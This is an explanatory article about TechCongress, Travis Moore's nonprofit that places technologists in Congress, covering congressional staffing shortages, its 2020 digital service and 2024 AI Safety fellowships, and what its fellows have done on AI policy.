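# TechCongress and AI: Travis Moore's fellowships for technologists in government

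## What TechCongress is and why Moore says Congress needs it

TechCongress is a nonpartisan American nonprofit that pays people with technical backgrounds to work in Congress for a year. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded it in 2015. In its main programme, the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, each fellow joins the office of one senator or representative, or the staff of one committee, and advises on matters such as encryption, election security and artificial intelligence. TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists since 2015, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026). Khan, who manages outreach at TechCongress, writes that the organisation has broadened its definition of "technologist". In the early years it looked for a degree or work experience in science or engineering, but it has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health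 researchers and economists.

### Who works for Congress

Every senator and representative has a personal office, whose staff answer constituents, follow legislation and recommend how to vote. Most of them are generalists who cover several subjects. Committee staff, who are divided by party, prepare hearings, bills and investigations, and are more likely to know one field well. Congress also has nonpartisan support agencies, including the Congressional Research Service, which writes background research, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

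*House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports that the House had 9,247 staff in 2023, only about 5 percent more than in 1977, and that members' staff had shifted from committees to personal offices. A November 2023 report by Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, describes staff losses in the places where specialists usually work. The staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. From 1994 to 2015, the GAO lost nearly 35 percent of its staff and the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27 percent.

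An outside organisation pays a congressional fellow to work in one of these offices for a limited time, so the office gets extra help without paying a salary. The House Ethics Committee lets members accept this help on certain conditions. An organisation with no ties to the office should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing, and members and staff may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, but the committee recommends that offices hold them to House rules anyway.

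### The vote behind the fellowship

Moore (2021), in *Travis Moore's Written Testimony before Congress*, told a House committee how the idea for TechCongress began. In 2013 he was legislative director, the senior policy aide, to Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. The House was about to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), a bill on how companies share information about cyber threats with the government, and Moore had to recommend how Waxman should vote. He was unsure what counted as personally identifiable information, or what it would mean for a company or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymise data. He could not find anyone on the congressional staff who could explain, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist.

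Moore (2018) had told the same story in *Solving the Tech Deficit on Capitol Hill*, but dated it to 2012. The House voted on versions of the bill in both years, so the discrepancy matters little. He also explained there that civil society groups wanted a "no" vote because the bill did not require companies to anonymise users' personal information before passing it on. A technical question therefore bore directly on the vote, and the only adviser Moore could find came from an industry with a stake in the answer.

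Moore had never had this trouble with health policy. The health subcommittee, he wrote, always tried to keep at least one physician on staff and had three when it worked on the Affordable Care Act. He told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that he had copied the model for TechCongress from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, a programme that has sent doctors, nurses and hospital administrators to Congress since 1973.

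*Congressional Technology Fellowship Program Launches* (Schuman, 2015) reported the announcement on 3 October 2015. Moore's partner was the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank that housed TechCongress until 2021, according to New America's *Travis Moore*. The first fellows started in early 2016, and by August 2018 there had been thirteen.

In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), Moore said he looks for candidates who have technical ability, work well in teams and plan to use the year to change careers. He also wants them to be able to explain technology in lay terms, because a fellow may have to tell a member of Congress how a phone stores data. TechCongress (2026) reported that the 2026 class began with three weeks of orientation on how bills become law and how offices work.

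### Moore's case for technical staff

Moore told New America that technology touches the jurisdiction of every committee, so a legislature cannot leave it to one specialist panel. The Brennan Center for Justice offers better evidence for this than Moore does, because its examples come from bills that few people would call technology policy. In 2009 Congress paid to digitise medical records but did not provide for moving them between hospitals, which slowed a $30 billion investment. Between 2005 and 2011 it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual" border fence of sensors, radars and cameras that did not work. There were signs of trouble by 2007, but Congress seems to have relied on the assurances of Boeing, the contractor. An engineer on a committee's staff might have caught either mistake, though that is a guess.

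He then argues that hardly anyone in Congress could do so. In 2018 Moore found seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. By 2021 his "best estimate" was fewer than twenty. He did not explain how he arrived at either figure, so the increase may reflect a wider search or a looser definition as much as new hiring. Still, a very low number is believable, because the Brennan Center found that only 2 percent of congressional staff hold a doctorate in any field.

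Moore blames Congress's shortage of technologists on how people get jobs there, rather than on a lack of willing candidates. He testified that 865 technologists had applied to his programmes over the previous year, some of them ready to take six-figure pay cuts. People reach Congress through campaigns, family connections and unpaid internships, and he used himself as an example, saying he got his first internship with Waxman in 2004 because his father had worked in the Senate.

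Pay is probably a larger part of the problem than this account suggests. The median House legislative assistant earned $78,605 in 2024 and the median legislative director $120,715, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*. Someone willing to take a large pay cut for one year of public service may not take one for ten, so the 865 applications are good evidence of interest in a fellowship but much weaker evidence of interest in a congressional career.

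Moore thinks legislators need knowledgeable staff in the room, sitting behind them, because the outside advisers Congress can consult are not there to inform them directly. In an interview for the Bertelsmann Foundation's *BFF Spotlight*, he gave the example of the 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company kept going when its users paid nothing. Zuckerberg answered, "Senator, we run ads," a line that The Fulcrum's *Congress has a tech problem. This fellowship wants to change that* described as one of the hearing's most memorable.

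The Hatch exchange is a weaker example than CISPA because anyone who used Facebook could have told the senator about the advertisements. Moore is more convincing on investigations, where a witness may give an accurate but useless answer. He told The Fulcrum that without technical expertise, "it's hard to know when you're being stonewalled."

Moore concluded that Congress needs technologists on its own staff, and that a fellowship is a practical way to start. He cited research from the Hewlett Foundation's cybersecurity programme that found it easier to teach policy to technical people than technology to policy people.

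Moore has sometimes overstated how unusual his programme is. In the Bertelsmann interview he said that, to his knowledge, "we are the only ones bringing technical expertise into the policymaking process." Taken literally, this is wrong. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed seven fellows in congressional offices in 1973, according to its *Program History*, and it still sends scientists and engineers there. Moore knew about the AAAS programme, because in 2018 he had named it as a model already at work in Congress. He made the remark while talking about enquiries from Europe, and perhaps he meant only that no one else concentrated on people from the tech sector.

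### What Moore has said about AI

Moore's fullest remarks on AI appear to be in the same interview. It is undated, but he said TechCongress was nine years old "as of last month" and would turn ten in January 2025, so the interview took place around February 2024. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the previous October, and senators had just finished the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with outside experts.

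Moore thought the executive branch was trying hard with too little money. He told the Bertelsmann Foundation that the executive order directed agencies to appoint chief AI officers and recruit AI specialists, but Congress had appropriated "almost no new dollars" for any of it, even while discussing AI at length and holding forums. He said agency budgets did not allow for what top AI engineers earn in the private sector.

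He was more critical of how Congress handled its own staffing. Discussion of AI talent centred on the executive branch, and he had not seen enough leaders ask what technical staff Congress would need, even though it risked losing the ones it had. By his reasoning, the forums could not fill that gap because they provided outside advice, which he considers insufficient. He saw the same weakness in Europe, which was legislating on AI while the United States was not. Members of the European Parliament had told him they had no technical staff.

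In his statements on AI, Moore discusses who should advise lawmakers. He deliberately leaves out what an AI law should require because TechCongress takes no positions on policy, and he gave even his views on advisers as personal opinions. When TechCongress announced a fellowship for AI specialists in federal agencies later in 2024, it similarly presented the programme as a way to show that government should hire such experts permanently. Moore still held this view in 2026, when he told Roll Call that technical expertise "needs to live in-house."

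The gap Moore described in 2024 had not closed by June 2026, when Transformer published *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In it, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said congressional staff come to him with no more direction than "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." Companies are ready to help them. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined, though not all of this was for AI. A staffer with a question about a language model is in much the same position as Moore was with CISPA.

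### Whether AI is too hard for Congress

Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disputes the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp. Commenting on the friendly hearing that lawmakers had given OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, she said that executives such as Google's Eric Schmidt were feeding this perception. She called it "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability away from elected officials and towards the industry that benefits.

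West was not talking about TechCongress, and Moore does not seem to have replied. Both fear that Congress will depend on industry for expertise, since Moore's founding story is about a congressional aide who had to ask a lobbyist. But Moore also wrote in 2018 that Congress was "living in the technological dark ages", and a company that wants to write its own rules could quote that line in its favor. Legislators already make many of the decisions in an AI bill, such as who pays when a product does harm, in other fields without an engineer's help. Moore's argument supports the reply that Congress's ignorance is a staffing problem that is cheap to fix, so it doesn't justify handing the subject to industry. That reply counters West's objection if the new experts are independent of the companies.

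### Why Congress does not hire the experts itself

Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, accepts that Congress lacks expertise and thinks technology fellowships are broadly good. But in comments to Transformer, he questioned why Congress relies on the private sector for brain power when it "can just hire it itself".

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a support agency that produced about 750 reports over 23 years. Committee heads asked for the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Its staff analyzed for two committees what different provisions of clean air legislation would do. Senator Chuck Grassley credited one study of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during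 Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. The office then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million.

In 2019 a House committee voted unanimously to recommend bringing the office back. Congress has instead built up a science and technology team inside the GAO. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 by August 2023. Kosar calls it "better than nothing".

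A revived office would have solved part of Moore's problem in the CISPA vote, because he could have called someone with no stake in the answer. The Brennan Center cites a study in which even the most ideological congressional staffers trusted neutral agencies like it twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. But a fellow on a senator's staff can recommend a vote or help one party's senators press a witness, which a neutral agency cannot do.

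Moore concedes Kosar's main point. He called the shortage "a problem that Congress ultimately has to solve itself" and described the fellowship as a way to get Congress to start hiring. Office budgets had by then fallen 35 percent in real terms since 2010. In 2021 he told the House committee that Congress had hired some of his alumni. Congress had also set up its own technology fellowship with the Defense Department, modeled on TechCongress. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) also describes the fellowship as a source of talent for Congress's long-term technical capacity.

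Congressional offices clearly want the fellows. Moore told Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech* that the average fellow in 2019 had offers from eight offices, and several senators made the pitch in person. The magazine took this as a sign of how badly the system had gone wrong, since the people competing for a handful of privately funded experts control the federal budget. Moore's answer leaves part of Kosar's question open, because an office that can get a technologist free each January has less reason to pay for one.

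## How the programme expanded: digital service in 2020, AI safety in 2024

TechCongress has added two programmes that it designed to be temporary. The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship of 2020 helped Congress work remotely during the pandemic, and the AI Safety Fellowship of 2024 offered AI specialists a year in federal agencies. Each time, TechCongress meant to pay a few experts for a fixed period, let their hosts see what they could do, and leave the hosts to create permanent posts. An office has more reason to hire its own technologist if it knows that it will not get another free one the next year.

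TechCongress calls this a "proof of concept" and says it has already worked once, because the House set up its own Digital Service after the 2020 fellowship. That is broadly right, but House leaders wanted a digital service before TechCongress got involved, and the AI programme began without most of the earlier programme's advantages.

### The digital service fellowship

On 12 March 2019 Steny Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader, told a House hearing that he and the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, were committed to creating a congressional digital service. Their model was the US Digital Service, which President Obama had created in 2014 to bring engineers and designers into the executive branch. It was the first hearing of the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a temporary bipartisan panel, which later recommended a task force on the idea. *The Congressional Digital Service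 Pilot Report* (Bogan, Prokop and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history. Leisel Bogan directed the TechCongress fellowship, and her co-authors were fellows in it.

The pandemic made the idea urgent. By mid-April 2020, every member's office was trying to work remotely in some form, but interns and aides still walked between offices collecting signatures in ink. That month, TechCongress advertised for a small technical team. The advertisement, which Vanderbilt University reposted as *Short-term Congressional Digital Service Fellowship* (2020), listed what Congress lacked, including a platform for digital signatures and the expertise to test video hearings or remote voting. TechCongress also warned that members and staff were relying on personal devices and unsupported messaging apps.

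The job was an eight-month "sprint" starting by 15 June, for people with at least five years of work or postgraduate study. Besides meeting the immediate need, TechCongress planned from the start to leave something permanent behind. It wanted to "galvanize the institution to build a Congressional Digital Service".

Moore made the case to the select committee at an online discussion on 15 May. The committee then hosted four fellows, and later a fifth, and lent them to three House offices: House Information Resources, which runs the chamber's computer systems; the Clerk, who receives bills; and the Whistleblower Ombuds, who advises members' offices on dealing with whistleblowers.

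Bogan and colleagues point out that outsiders kept asking why Congress didn't just vote by video, although the obstacles were constitutional as well as technical. A legislature needs a quorum, a minimum number of members present, and the House had to adopt emergency rules before members could vote by proxy.

### What the digital service fellows built, and what they did not

The fellows worked on two tools that TechCongress still cites. One is the eHopper, an email-based replacement for the wooden box in which members deposit new bills. The Clerk's staff built it over a weekend in early April 2020 and had it running on 7 April, before any fellow arrived. Members had submitted more than 2,000 bills through it by September. Later that year a fellow worked on improvements, producing a proof of concept and revised descriptions of what users needed.

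The other tool is Quill, which lets members sign joint letters electronically. It grew out of software that an aide to Senator Jack Reed had made years earlier, and the Senate was already rolling it out when the fellowship began. Two fellows helped promote it to House offices and gave feedback on its features. The House launched its version in May 2021, and more than 430 member and committee offices had enrolled by the end of that year, according to Catherine Szpindor, who oversaw the House's technology as its chief administrative officer (*Statement of the Honorable Catherine L. Szpindor*, 2022).

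TechCongress (2025) listed "creating" the eHopper and Quill among its fellows' achievements when it advertised its next round of fellowships, but the fellows' own report shows that other people created both tools. The fellows improved one and helped to spread the other, which was useful work in an emergency.

Some of the fellows' less visible work is easier to attribute to them. The engineer in the whistleblower office advised on guidelines for keeping sources confidential and wrote a preliminary report on whether commercial whistleblowing software could run on House systems. Other fellows assessed the databases that offices use to answer constituents. They also found that offices were unknowingly duplicating one another's technical projects, and they acted as informal go-betweens.

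### How the House came to have its own Digital Service

In April 2021 Hoyer testified before the select committee again. He said the committee had "successfully piloted that idea" and that he now hoped for a permanent version (Hoyer, 2021, *Hoyer Testimony Before the House Select Committee*). Two weeks later Moore gave the committee a similar account, crediting Hoyer and McCarthy with the proposal and his fellows with the trial.

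Szpindor announced the House Digital Service in January 2022, describing it as a response to the select committee's recommendations. She did not mention TechCongress, though she planned to use fellows from other agencies and the private sector. Hewitt Jones noted in *House of Representatives to launch new digital services team* that TechCongress and other nonprofits had tried for years to bring technologists into Congress through digital service fellowships.

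Derek Kilmer, who chaired the select committee, gave the fellows more credit than anyone else in the House. In the hearing record *Congress and Technology* (House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, 2022), he said the committee had recommended a digital service task force and then brought in four fellows to demonstrate the idea's worth. Their "small wins", he said, "resulted in the creation of an official House Digital Service". He did not name TechCongress in that statement either. Kilmer was also praising his own committee, so he had some reason to simplify the story.

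Other House accounts of the service do not mention the fellows. In testimony on the same day as Kilmer's remarks, Stephen Dwyer, an adviser to Hoyer, credited the service to the chief administrative officer and the select committee (*Stephen H. Dwyer, ModCom Testimony, 6/23/2022*). Bogan and colleagues list Dwyer among the people behind the original idea. The House Subcommittee on Modernization's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024) traced the service to the select committee's recommendation.

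These accounts are compatible if the fellowship was a trial run for a plan that House leaders already supported. TechCongress supplied the people and the money when the House needed both, so the House did not have to pay for an experiment that might fail. The House might well have created a digital service anyway, given who was asking for it, but perhaps not by 2022.

The team it created has a narrower role than the fellows had recommended. Bogan and colleagues wanted a service for all of Congress that would connect its offices, build technology and advise on policy, particularly on laws that agencies need technology to carry out. Szpindor's list of duties covered finding and building software for House offices but not advising on legislation, so an aide facing a vote like the one on CISPA, the cybersecurity bill that had stumped Moore, would still have to seek advice elsewhere.

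The Senate was not included. In May 2022, a former fellow asked senators for a task force to study whether Congress should have its own digital service (Prokop, 2022, *Testimony on the FY 2023 Appropriations Bill for the Senate*).

The House team also faced early doubts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Building Digital Capacity in Congress* warned that the team had no charter and a poorly defined scope, and could stagnate inside its parent bureaucracy. The team has since produced tools steadily. In 2024 it released a shared calendar of votes and hearings, called HouseCal, and a dashboard that shows managers what House staff earn.

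By December 2025 it was piloting CaseCompass, which its director, Ward (2025), described in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*. CaseCompass uses AI to sort anonymised requests for help that constituents had sent to 14 members' offices, so the offices can see which federal agencies are causing trouble, where and when.

### The AI Safety Fellowship

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies many AI tasks. For example, the Commerce Department had to write guidelines for testing AI models, and the Energy Department had to develop ways of checking whether models could contribute to nuclear or biological threats.

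TechCongress responded by offering to place several mid- to late-career technologists in agencies for twelve months, starting in August or September 2024. It named Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy as possible hosts, and would decide each placement when it offered the fellowship. The stipend was $190,000 a year, far above what House legislative directors typically earn. Most fellows would have to work in Washington or San Francisco, after a federal background check.

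TechCongress expected applicants to have seven or more years of work or postgraduate study in AI, computer science or a related field, but said that successful candidates might not meet every requirement. An independent board would choose the fellows from applications with names and other identifying details removed. Fellows had to sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest, which covered the financial interests of partners and dependents. This matters because the programme is meant to give government advice independent of the AI companies, and many people with the right experience would have worked for one.

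Ten days before the deadline, dschwarz publicised the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, giving the closing date as 12 June. The post described the jobs as being in Congress until a commenter pointed out that they were in the executive branch.

The work was mostly research and advice. Fellows might assess AI threats with experts from across government, or study auditing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They might help write technical guidelines, or advise an agency's leadership and its chief AI officer. They would also be "informing" automated capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, while other engineers built them.

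TechCongress acknowledged that its choice of branch looked odd ("I know 'congress' is in our name, but…") and explained that its mission is to support government as a whole and encourage it to invest in technical skills. Its fellows in Congress were already advising lawmakers on AI, but the executive order had assigned the urgent work to the agencies.

It also promised never to run the programme again, calling it a "stopgap". An agency that wanted to keep such expertise would have to find the money for it.

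The plan's weakness is that the agencies may not have needed convincing. In June 2024 the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the rest of the government, announced eleven Presidential Innovation Fellows from the private sector who would work on AI for a year. Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024) described them as the scheme's first cohort devoted entirely to AI, recruited to meet a requirement of Biden's order. The White House and at least some agencies already wanted AI specialists. By Moore's own account, they lacked money, which fellows have no power to appropriate.

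### What became of it

It is unclear how many people, if any, took up the AI Safety Fellowship. TechCongress does not appear to have published the fellows' names, their number or their host agencies. Christina You wrote in *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress* (2025) that the digital service and AI safety programmes "have met the challenges of emerging technology", but gave no results for the AI safety programme. All fourteen placements that TechCongress announced for 2025 were in Congress.

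President Trump revoked the Biden order that defined the fellows' job in January 2025. Any fellow who had started on schedule would have been four or five months into the fellowship year. There seems to be no public account of whether such fellows stayed on, moved to other work or left. No agency is known to have created a permanent post because of the programme.

TechCongress also lists the fellowship on its website as the AI Security Fellowship. The description is nearly identical, with "security" in place of "safety" in most passages, and it still ties the work to the 2023 order. The conflict-of-interest section keeps the old name. TechCongress gives no reason for the change.

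The digital service fellowship had much better conditions for creating something lasting. House leaders of both parties had asked for a digital service a year before the fellows arrived, and a committee set up to modernise the House hosted them. Congress also controlled the money. It opened an account for House modernisation projects with $2 million in fiscal 2021 and was adding $10 million a year by fiscal 2023. When Republicans took over the House in 2023, they kept the Digital Service and worked with it on new tools.

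Demand for the AI posts came from a presidential order that the next president could cancel. An agency impressed by its fellow would still have had to ask Congress for the funds to hire one. TechCongress also scheduled the fellowship year to run across a presidential election, so the programme's future depended on the result. Even if every fellow had done excellent work, the posts might not have led to permanent jobs.

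### New fields and state legislatures

TechCongress has since expanded through its main programme, the Congressional Innovation Fellowship. For the 2026 fellowship, it began recruiting experts in digital service delivery, climate technology, criminal justice and space science. It had first recruited digital service specialists in 2020, for an eight-month emergency team, and now recruits them as a regular part of the programme.

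TechCongress placed fourteen fellows in 2025 and aimed for twenty in 2026. Sixteen arrived in January 2026, as the House introduced new rules for fellows. According to the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025), a fellow may serve no more than twelve months in any five years, and the office must certify that it is following House rules before the fellow can get an identity card. The limit seems to apply to each fellow, so an office can still take a new fellow every year.

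TechCongress is also helping others copy its model. On 21 and 22 October 2025 it held a forum in Washington with S&T Impact Advisory Group, which supports science advice programmes in the states. People from fourteen states discussed adding technology specialists to fellowships in their legislatures. Some already ran such programmes, while others had planning grants from the National Conference of State Legislatures or were only considering the idea. They compared budgets and recruitment methods, and TechCongress reported that their biggest difficulty was raising money.

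## What TechCongress fellows have done on AI in Congress

Congressional Innovation Fellows do TechCongress's AI work inside Congress. They write memos, letters and questions that go out under a legislator's name, so their own names rarely appear on them. TechCongress publishes where each fellow served and which subjects they covered, but the evidence of what they did there is usually their own account, written afterwards for TechCongress's blog.

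### From application to placement

Moore told New America in 2021 that each recruitment cycle typically drew 200 to 300 applications. TechCongress reviews the applications over the summer and interviews candidates in several rounds, sending them a guide before each. The application includes a policy memo. Applicants may use generative AI to brainstorm or edit the memo, but Khan warns that heavy use is noticeable and hides what draws an applicant to Congress. Many fellows have never worked in government, and Khan describes the fellowship year as "essentially, a master's in Congress".

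The three-week orientation in January 2026 began with the structure of Congress, the committees' jurisdictions and the outside groups that deal with legislators. In the second week fellows learned to plan a hearing, write letters and write memos that summarise an issue and recommend what the member should do. Two former fellows presented legislative efforts they had worked on, B Cavello on algorithmic accountability and Lacey Strahm on national data privacy. Orientation ended with a reception on 29 January for offices that might want a fellow. According to TechCongress, those present included offices working on export controls, national security and the electricity grid.

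Fellows then interviewed with offices through February and March. TechCongress says that equal numbers join Democrats and Republicans, and its placement lists roughly match that. *Where They're Serving* for 2025 lists seven fellows with Democrats and seven with Republicans. The 2026 edition lists eight with Democrats, six with Republicans, and one with the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given. Those fifteen placements are one fewer than the sixteen fellows who arrived in January and five short of TechCongress's target. TechCongress has not explained either shortfall.

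### How the office decides the work

Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent 2025 with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, which TechCongress published in June 2026, she wrote that "no two fellows have anything close to the same experience". A fellow's work depends on the chamber, on whether the host is a personal office or a committee, and on how much freedom the member and senior aides allow. Luján sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing or a markup (a session to amend and vote on bills) almost every week. Halfway through the year, when Commerce was on its twelfth markup, Nickelson met a fellow who was excited about their own committee's first.

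A fellow's office also determines which part of AI policy they work on. Two of the 2026 fellows cover data centres in the House. Jeremy Yu handles power transmission, permits and data centre infrastructure for Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican. Katherine Jin covers data centres, AI regulation, ethics and automation for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. On the House Judiciary Committee, Joe Putnik's work for the Republican majority in 2025 included AI and free speech. Yalini Prabhakaran now covers AI, intellectual property and surveillance for the committee's Democratic minority.

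Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection when she applied for the fellowship in 2019, she told Roll Call, but she was placed with the Speaker of the House.

### Hearings, and the one with Sam Altman

Committee business took up most of Nickelson's time. Before each hearing or markup that Luján planned to attend, his team spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and checked the senator's record on the subject. Then they wrote questions that he could ask and a witness could answer in the five minutes each senator gets. For hearings of the telecommunications subcommittee, where Luján was the senior Democrat, the team also wrote his opening statement and chose and prepared the Democrats' witness.

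Somebody did similar work for the best-known AI hearing of 2023, held on 16 May, at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the other witnesses as Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the session, and *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023) records nine senators present.

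TechCongress's website lists "helping organize" this hearing first among its fellows' contributions. It does not name the fellow or describe the help, which could have been substantive, such as choosing the witnesses, or only logistical.

TechCongress's placement lists do not identify the fellow. The January 2023 list has nobody with Blumenthal or the subcommittee. The full roster, on the page headed *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, shows only one fellow with Blumenthal in any year, Collin Anderson in 2018. The closest match is Divya Goel of the June 2022 class, who would have been near the end of the fellowship year. But Goel served the Democratic staff of a different panel, the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, and nothing connects Goel to the hearing. Perhaps Blumenthal's staff included a former fellow, or a fellow elsewhere helped informally. Until TechCongress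 names the person, the claim is weak evidence of what the fellowship achieved.

The hearing did not lead quickly to legislation. Fortune (2023) reported at the time no immediate sign of sweeping AI rules from Congress. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI.

### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. With Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, he hosted nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The forums were closed to the public and the press, but Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, pieced together who attended and what they discussed. The roughly 165 guests included chief executives, academics, union leaders and campaigners, and the topics ranged from copyright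 to national security.

At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, Schumer asked 17 guests to give, in thirty seconds or less, their probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. At the ninth, on national security, most of the 21 guests came from technology or defence companies. A senator at either session could have used an adviser who knew the subject and did not work for the industry.

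Joel Burke's *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* appears to show TechCongress supplying that adviser. Burke wrote that "as a TechCongress fellow you are in a unique position" to use your expertise. For example, he said his time at an AI startup had informed his work for Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, on the forums and on several amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill.

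However, Burke's TechCongress fellowship began in January 2022 in the House, with August Pfluger, a Texas Republican. He worked on technology, defence and energy, according to TechCongress' *Joel Burke*. A one-year term would have ended months before the first forum, so he must have worked on the forums in a later job.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit started with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, probably paid for that job. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Rounds's office had a Horizon fellow. Photographs showed that fellow at the September forum. Politico did not name the fellow, but the description fits Burke. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, describes Burke as a former "AI Fellow" for Rounds but does not name a sponsor.

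TechCongress seems to have had no fellow with any of the four hosts during the forums. Neither its January 2023 list nor *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) includes one. Fellows from other programmes did work in the hosts' offices. Heinrich had Max Katz, whom Open Philanthropy listed as an AI fellow supporting the Senate AI Caucus, and Young had Duncan Wright, a mathematician on an AAAS fellowship. Axios reported in July 2023 that Wright was researching policy options and helping to draft legislation, though permanent aides led the AI work for both Young and Rounds.

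TechCongress fellows may still have contributed from other offices. Anita Rao covered AI for John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Matthew Spence covered it for Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. Both senators attended at least part of the ninth forum. Preparing a senator for such a meeting is ordinary work for a fellow, but there is no public account of Rao or Spence doing it.

The forums were meant to lead to bills, and Rounds said after the last one that it was time for the committees to step in. The hosts then published a roadmap of topics for the committees to consider. MitchellNow, a South Dakota news site, described it as a summary of the forums' findings. By early 2024, Young had a TechCongress fellow, Evan DiPetrillo, whose portfolio in that year's placement list was AI and national security. The sources don't show whether DiPetrillo worked on the roadmap.

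Burke also wrote that amendments he had drafted for the defence bill became law. He did not identify them or say whether he drafted them for Rounds or Pfluger. If he drafted them during his year with Pfluger, they would be among the few pieces of enacted legislation that a TechCongress fellow has claimed to have drafted.

### Algorithmic accountability and bias in medicine

According to TechCongress, Cavello supported legislative work on algorithmic accountability as a 2021 fellow with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Algorithmic accountability is the idea that companies should have to examine the automated systems they use to make decisions about people. TechCongress does not name a bill, but Wyden's main measure on the subject is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of such systems in areas like housing and credit. He introduced it in 2019 and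 reintroduced it in 2022 and 2023 after earlier versions failed to pass.

Work on a bill that is reintroduced every few years continues after any one fellow leaves. Sophie Song, of the January 2023 class, covered algorithmic accountability for Wyden two years after Cavello. TechCongress has placed five fellows with Wyden since 2017, including Daniel Reichert, who is working on privacy, cybersecurity and consumer protection in 2026. These placements give Wyden's office regular technical help, but each new fellow has to learn the job from the beginning.

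Crystal Grant, a geneticist, joined Elizabeth Warren's office in 2020, when Democrats were in the Senate minority and most legislation needed sixty votes. In her account for TechCongress, she explained that she focused her year on oversight rather than legislation because questioning agencies and companies about what they do offered the best chance of changing something. She also worked on three bills, but none were introduced.

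One of Grant's oversight projects was on racial bias in clinical algorithms, the formulas and software that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk or choose a treatment. She wrote that raising the issue prompted the federal government to investigate it for the first time. In September 2020, Warren and other Democrats asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funds research on medical care, to review such algorithms, and the following March the agency asked the public for evidence. The timing fits Grant's account, but it does not show how much she contributed to the Democrats' request, and medical researchers were already raising the issue.

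Grant also said that research into biased medical devices led the Food and Drug Administration to act, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention corrected its figures on the risk of death from COVID for people of color after she examined its statistical methods. She worked on how tenant-screening algorithms could worsen the housing crisis, but reported no outcome. These are her own claims, and an agency may have several reasons to act. Still, a letter from a senator can get an answer within months, while a bill often takes longer than a fellow's year to reach a vote.

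### The 2025 and 2026 fellows

AI has become the most common subject in the fellows' portfolios. TechCongress mentions AI for eight of the fourteen fellows placed in 2025 and nine of the fifteen placed in 2026. The table lists some of these fellows.

| Year | Fellow | Office | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Lauren Luo | Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D) | AI, with privacy, antitrust and consumer protection |
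| 2025 | Anna Nickelson | Sen. Ben Ray Luján (D) | AI, with social media, broadband and telecommunications |
| 2025 | Matt Burtell | Sen. Cynthia Lummis (R) | AI and competition policy |
| 2025 | Connor Sandagata | Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | AI and science policy |
| 2025 | Akash Wasil | House select committee on China (R) | AI, semiconductors and export controls |
| 2026 | Kent Keil | Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | AI, data, quantum computing and workforce policy |
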